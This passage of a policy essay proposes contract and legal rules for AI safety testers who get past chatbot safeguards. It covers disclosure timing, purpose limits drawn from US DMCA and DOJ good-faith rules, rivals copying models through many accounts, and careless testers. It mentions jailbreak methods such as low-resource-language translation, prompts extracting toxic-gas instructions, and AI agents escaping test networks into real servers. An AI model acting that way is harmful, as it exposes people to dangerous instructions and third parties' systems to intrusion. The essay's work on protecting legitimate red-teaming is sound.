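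Sometimes even a general description reveals the method. Anyone who heard that GPT-4's safeguards were weaker in less common languages could try to get around them with a translation tool. For a flaw like this, the tester might have to leave out the type of request as well as the wording.

Once the developer has repaired the flaw, the requests that exposed it are much safer to publish, and other researchers can learn from them. Publishing the chatbot's answers remains about as risky as before, because instructions for making a toxic gas still work even if the chatbot no longer gives them.

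### Amending the illustrative clause

Paragraph 3 of the illustrative clause lets testers share results only as far as safety requires. That wording is too strict for the medical finding, because a developer could argue that safety required a private report and not a newspaper article. It is also too vague for the toxic gas case, because it doesn't specify what the tester must withhold or for how long. The following text would replace it.

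> 3. The tester may use the results only to assess or improve the safety of AI systems, and may not use them to train a competing model or to commit an unlawful act. The tester may publish the results without the developer's approval, except for any prompt, method or answer that would clearly give significant help to someone trying to cause serious harm. The tester must report such material promptly to the developer, and may also give it to the competent authority and to other developers whose models may have the same flaw. Thirty days after reporting the flaw, the tester may publish a general description that does not reveal the method, even if the developer has not repaired the flaw. The tester may publish the prompt or method once it no longer works on the affected models, or if the authority agrees. An agreement made in return for payment or special access may delay publication, but no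 agreement may prevent the tester from reporting to the developer, the authority or other affected developers.

Article 6(2)(b) requires secrecy by default, whereas this text allows sharing unless an exception applies. The tester could publish the medical finding the same day. The word "clearly" favors testers in borderline cases, so a developer could not suppress an embarrassing result merely by calling it dangerous.

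A 30-day deadline is shorter than the usual 90 days, but it matches Anthropic's own target for serious flaws in other people's software and is somewhat shorter than the EU code's maximum of 30 business days. If the developer has done nothing by then, the tester may tell the public that the safeguards still fail, but not how to defeat them, which is less than a tester could disclose about ordinary software. This puts some pressure on the developer without giving criminals the method.

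The weakest part is the condition that the method must have stopped working on all the affected models, because the slowest developer would decide when it could be published. If one of the models is downloadable, old copies will stay vulnerable however quickly the developer releases a new version. In those cases the authority would have to decide whether publication would do more good than harm, so it would need staff who understood the flaw.

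## Whether a limit on purpose keeps out misuse

Publication rules can stop a dangerous method from spreading, but they apply only after a tester has got past the model's safeguards. The purpose limit in the illustrative clause is meant to reserve that step for people looking for safety flaws. It has to deal with attackers who pose as researchers, rivals who use testing as cover for copying the model, and honest testers who do damage by accident.

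Europe's experience with Article 6 provides little evidence about any of these. The closest evidence comes from the United States, where two rules protect security researchers based partly on why they acted.

### How American rules define good faith

The Copyright Office refused to exempt AI research from section 1201 in 2024, but security research has had an exemption since 2015. According to Rapid7's *New DMCA Exemption Is a Positive Step for Security Researchers* (2015), the first version covered consumer devices, voting machines, motor vehicles, and medical implants that no patient was using. Researchers had to wait 12 months before starting on anything except voting machines. They could break a lock "solely" for good-faith testing, investigation or correction of a security flaw, and only in a controlled environment designed to avoid harm.

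The computer scientists Felten and Halderman later asked the Office to remove most of these limits, including the list of devices, the controlled environment and the word "solely". They also objected to the condition that the research must not violate any other law, because a researcher who broke the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act would lose protection under copyright law too. The 2018 wording, in TLPC's *Section 1201 Security Research Exemption*, has no device list and covers other people's computers if the owner or operator agrees, but it keeps "solely" and the condition about other laws. In 2021 the Office replaced that condition with a warning that the exemption is not a defence under other laws. GitHub's *The Copyright Office expands your security research rights* (2021) interprets the new rule as broad enough to cover privacy research.

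The limits on devices and surroundings loosened over six years, but the limit on purpose, expressed by the word "solely", stayed. According to the transcript of the U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Public Hearing* (2024), the Office had looked for evidence that the word discouraged legitimate research and found none. Researchers had worried that it might exclude academics who publish their findings and employees who find flaws as part of their job. Harley Geiger of the Hacking Policy Council recalled that the Office had clarified that it excluded neither. Amit Elazari of OpenPolicy still wanted to leave the word out of any AI exemption, because it was unclear how it applied to people who earn bounties or test systems commercially.

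*Accepted Practices for Good-Faith Security Research* points out that the U.S. Justice Department's 2022 charging policy uses a very similar definition. To meet it, according to *Department of Justice Announces New Policy for Charging Cases*, people must access a computer solely to test for, investigate or correct a security flaw. They must work in a manner "designed to avoid any harm to individuals or the public" and use what they learn primarily to make that kind of system, or its users, safer.

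Crowell & Moring's *DOJ’s Revised Prosecutorial Guidelines* (2022) explains that prosecutors should drop a case if the evidence shows that the defendant's conduct was good-faith research and that the defendant intended it to be. Good intentions therefore do not excuse reckless conduct. Calling something research is not enough either, and the department gives the example of someone who looks for flaws to extort money from a device's owner. Prosecutors must consult the department's computer crime specialists before bringing any charge under the act. If the specialists advise against a charge, prosecutors must inform the Deputy Attorney General, and sometimes get approval, before bringing it. A test of purpose needs this kind of expert review more than most rules do, because an inexperienced prosecutor could easily mistake a tester's tools for a criminal's.

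There is little sign that people have abused either rule. Lawyers for film, music, video game and disc companies opposed the AI exemption at the 2024 hearing. An example of someone using the security exemption as cover for piracy would have helped their case, but none of them gave one during the discussion. David Taylor, who represented the body that licenses DVD copy protection, cited the security exemption as a model of careful rulemaking.

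This is encouraging but fairly weak evidence. Successful abuse might go unnoticed, and the exemption does not cover uninvited tests on other people's servers.

Researchers also still face legal risk. New America's *Cybersecurity Research Shouldn't Be a Crime* describes good-faith researchers who work in fear of legal threats, lawsuits and criminal penalties. At the hearing, HackerOne's Ilona Cohen said that testers hired to examine a customer's product sometimes find a flaw in another company's underlying AI model, and that some had worried about whether to report it.

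HackerOne's *Request to Develop a Charging Policy under the CFAA* (2024) asked for explicit protection for AI testing, but the Justice Department had given no further guidance by January 2026, according to CyberScoop. The available evidence therefore suggests that the American rules fail to protect honest researchers more often than they protect dishonest ones.

### An attacker who poses as a researcher

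An attacker and a tester may send identical prompts, so a purpose limit does not help the developer tell them apart when the prompts arrive. It helps later, if investigators find evidence of the attacker's purpose, such as messages to an accomplice or a demand for money, because the attacker then loses the protection that a tester would keep. Without a purpose limit, the law would have to either let everyone bypass safeguards or let only people with approval do so.

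A milder version of this problem came up at the hearing. Michael Ayers, who represented the licensing body for Blu-ray copy protection, imagined a disc player with an AI tool that sharpens the picture. He asked whether someone could break into the player, and perhaps get at the film, by claiming to check whether the tool treated people of different races equally. Geiger thought this was exactly the sort of research the exemption should protect, and noted that the draft forbade anyone to use the results for infringement. But someone who used this pretext to copy the film would still have copied it. The illustrative clause mostly avoids this problem because it gives a right to test a model, not to open everything on the device that runs it.

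The common argument that exemptions do little harm because criminals ignore the law anyway is largely right about deterrence. A person planning a poisoning will not give up because a chatbot's terms of service forbid jailbreaking. But an exemption could hinder enforcement. Suppose the police find someone with a collection of jailbreaks and no poison. Unauthorised access to a computer might be the only charge available, and the suspect could claim to have been doing research. A legislator could reduce this problem by requiring suspects to produce a record made before the test, so that prosecutors would not have to disprove a story invented after the arrest.

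An exemption could do more harm by making it difficult for developers to block attackers. Morgan Reed of ACT, the app industry association, asked at the hearing whether companies could still shut out an "unknown hacker". Reed argued that, to a company, someone who tests its system without warning is potentially malicious, and that blocking that person's email address and credit card is good security. Geiger replied that the proposed exemption would not stop companies from suspending accounts. It would only protect researchers from liability under section 1201.

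That reply answers Reed's objection where a rule only prevents lawsuits, since developers rarely stop criminals by suing them. It does not answer the objection to the illustrative clause, because paragraph 6 also restricts suspensions. This technical safe harbour is the protection testers need most and the one attackers could most easily exploit.

The record that paragraph 6 requires gives some protection against this, since few attackers would want to identify themselves and describe what they had done. But some could use a false identity, so the developer would need time to check the record before restoring access.

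The law could also be stricter about particularly dangerous tests. Senator Warner's office (2024) argued that research that undermines provenance measures, which show where an image or recording came from, should get no protection "absent very clear indicia of good faith". A legislator could similarly protect tests involving weapons information only for people who had registered them beforehand.

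### A rival that copies the model

Reed also asked about a company that examines a competitor's model for bias and then trains its own model on the answers. Geiger thought this would probably not be "solely for purposes of good faith AI trustworthiness research", because building a commercial product is much further from research than publishing a paper or doing a salaried job.

This interpretation is reasonable but would be hard to apply. The rival might do a real study of bias, publish it, and decide a year later to train a model on the answers it had kept. To show that the original test was unprotected, the developer would have to prove that the rival had planned this from the start. The ban on training in paragraph 3 of the clause avoids this difficulty because it applies whatever the rival originally intended.

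Companies can copy models on a large scale without any research exemption. In February 2026 Anthropic reported that three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude to improve their own models. The accounts averaged fewer than 700 exchanges each, less than the 1,000 questions in the medical test described earlier. A limit on queries per account would therefore block many honest testers before it blocked a rival that spread its queries across many accounts.

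The total number of queries is more revealing, because there is a limit to how many a tester needs. In the medical test, with its 3% failure rate, the margin of error shrinks with the square root of the number of questions:

| Questions asked | Approximate 95% margin of error |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.1 percentage points |
| 10,000 | 0.3 percentage points |
| 1,000,000 | 0.03 percentage points |

A hospital deciding whether to use the chatbot might want to ask it 10,000 questions, but it has no use for the extra precision of a million. A fixed cap would still be a mistake, because rare failures take far more queries to find. If a model gives a catastrophic answer once in 100,000 conversations, a tester needs about 300,000 conversations for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. It is better to make testers justify the number of queries they run. Someone looking for rare failures can also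 delete most of the harmless answers, which a rival would want to keep.

Proving that a company broke the ban on training would be harder than proving that it copied a program. A court can compare two programs' code, but similar answers from two models may not prove a breach. The developers may have used the same public text, or one model may have been trained on answers that someone else had published. The best evidence would probably be the company's records, or an employee willing to talk about them.

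### An honest tester who does damage

A purpose limit does not keep out careless testers, because they have the purpose the law protects. The organisations whose tests let AI models break into real computer systems in 2026 were trying to make AI safer. A law based only on purpose would have excused them.

The American definition deals with this by requiring that people design their work to avoid harm. That standard is sensible because it depends on the precautions they took, not on whether harm happened to occur. Anthropic's disclosure policy also covers both purpose and conduct. It defines good-faith research as testing for the "sole purpose" of finding a reportable vulnerability, and it limits researchers to what is "minimally required" to prove that the flaw exists, as CyberScoop reported.

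Testing can also cause less dramatic harm. Steven Englund, who represented the film, music, game and news industries, pointed out at the hearing that limits on requests and accounts divide a service's capacity among its users, so someone who evades them may take resources from others. Shayne Longpre, a co-author of the 2024 safe harbour proposal, replied that the researchers he knew of paid for their accounts and used the services normally. Payment covers some of the cost, but a script that slows the service down still harms other customers.

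### Checks that other people can see

When someone decompiles a program under Article 6, the program's owner can inspect the finished product for misuse. The developer of a hosted AI model has a record of every prompt but cannot see what the tester does with the answers. Checks on AI testing should therefore use those records, but they also need another way to track how testers use the answers.

| Check | What it helps to establish | How a dishonest tester might evade it |
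|---|---|---|
| Registration | Who is responsible for a group of accounts | Use a false identity or a front organisation |
| A test plan | Whether the prompts fit the stated question | Write a plausible plan for something else |
| Logs | Whether the tester followed the plan and stopped when it was complete | Continue from another account |
| Volume limits | Whether the tester collected more than necessary | Claim to be looking for rare failures |
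| Prompt reporting | Whether the tester gave the developer a chance to fix the flaw | Report one jailbreak and keep another |
| No training on outputs | Whether anyone used the answers to build a model | Train in secret |

The clause requires testers to record their purpose and method beforehand, but not to give the record to anyone. A dishonest tester could write the record after getting caught and backdate it. Depositing it with a university or public authority would solve this. Testers who feared a leak could deposit only a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the record. The hash reveals nothing useful about the record's contents, but a court can later use it to confirm that nobody has changed them.

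Registration should not depend on the developer's reply. Reed regretted that researchers had not simply contacted the companies, and offered to help them do so. But Longpre said that researchers at his MIT lab had emailed OpenAI about a possible study and never received an answer. Thousands of people want to test these models, he added, while a company may have one or two employees to handle their requests. If registration took effect as soon as an outside body received it, researchers could proceed without waiting for the developer to answer.

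Reed also wondered whether good-faith researchers might receive a token, a digital credential that would let them past normal security. Geiger and Longpre said they were not asking for one. A developer could easily use tokens to recognise testers and treat them differently from ordinary users, and criminals would have a good reason to steal them.

Reporting a jailbreak promptly may be the best sign of good faith, because the developer can then fix the model so that an attacker can no longer use the jailbreak. But an attacker with several jailbreaks could report one and keep the rest, so a report should count in a tester's favour without being conclusive.

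### Four testers under the illustrative clause

A university group measuring bias asks a chatbot 4,000 times for salary advice for job applicants who differ only in name. The developer might mistake these repetitive queries for an attempt to copy the model. If the developer suspends the group's account, the group can get it back because it has a dated plan that explains the repetition and the number of queries.

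The purpose of the test matters here mainly because a court would have to decide whether unequal salary advice is "harmful output". If it is, the clause protects the group even if the researchers dislike the company and hope to embarrass it, because protection depends on what the test is for.

The group might also want to open accounts in the names of invented people, which Elazari called "sock puppeting" at the hearing. The Justice Department does not consider creating fictional accounts on hiring or housing sites enough by itself to justify federal charges. It is less clear that the clause would cover such accounts, because a developer could argue that an account in a false name does not give "lawful access". A legislator who wanted to protect this kind of research would have to say so in the clause.

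Suppose a hobbyist writes a plan, then tries 40 ways of getting a chatbot to explain how to make a toxic gas. The last one works. The hobbyist stops there and reports the prompt to the developer that evening, so the clause protects them. It would not protect someone who sent the same 40 prompts, then asked where to buy the ingredients and told nobody, because the later questions were not necessary to find the flaw.

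These two people differ in purpose, but a court would have to infer that from their conduct and would sometimes get it wrong. A well-meaning hobbyist who had never heard of the clause would probably have no written plan, and so would lose its protection. A careful attacker could write a plan and report the jailbreak, but would still have the instructions after the developer repaired the model. This is the strongest reason to require registration for tests that involve weapons, even though registration would discourage some amateurs.

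**A rival collecting millions of answers** says it is measuring how often a developer's model gives dangerous medical advice. It asks three million questions and keeps every answer. If the failure rate is about 3%, the margin of error is about 0.02 percentage points, far more precise than any safety decision requires. The rival has therefore broken the rule in paragraph 2 against unnecessary queries, and the developer may close its accounts without proving why the rival wanted the answers.

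If the rival had asked only 10,000 questions, the test could have been legitimate. Competitors have the skills to find one another's mistakes, and the clause does not exclude them. The rival would break paragraph 3 only if it trained a competing model on the answers. In both versions, the company's actions matter more than its initial intent.

An evaluator runs an AI agent to test whether a publicly available model can break into computers. The evaluator builds a practice network but forgets to disconnect it from the internet, and the agent breaks into a real company's server. The evaluator's purpose is beyond dispute, so the case depends only on conduct. Failing to check the connection would almost certainly breach the duty in paragraph 2 to take reasonable care, and the evaluator would lose the clause's protection.

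But suppose the evaluator took every reasonable precaution and the agent escaped through a flaw that nobody knew about. Paragraph 5 of the original clause provides that protected testing does not count as unauthorised access to "a computer". Read literally, this could protect the evaluator against the company whose server the agent entered, although that company had nothing to do with the test. The paragraph should be narrower:

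> 5. Contract terms contrary to this clause are void. As against the developer, protected testing does not infringe copyright, violate trade secrets or breach rules against circumvention. It does not count as unauthorised access to the computers that run the developer's model. This clause does not permit access to any other computer without its owner's authorisation.

The evaluator's liability to the other company would then depend on the ordinary law on computer misuse and negligence. The evaluator could still argue that it had taken precautions and had not intended to enter the server, but it could not rely on the research exemption.
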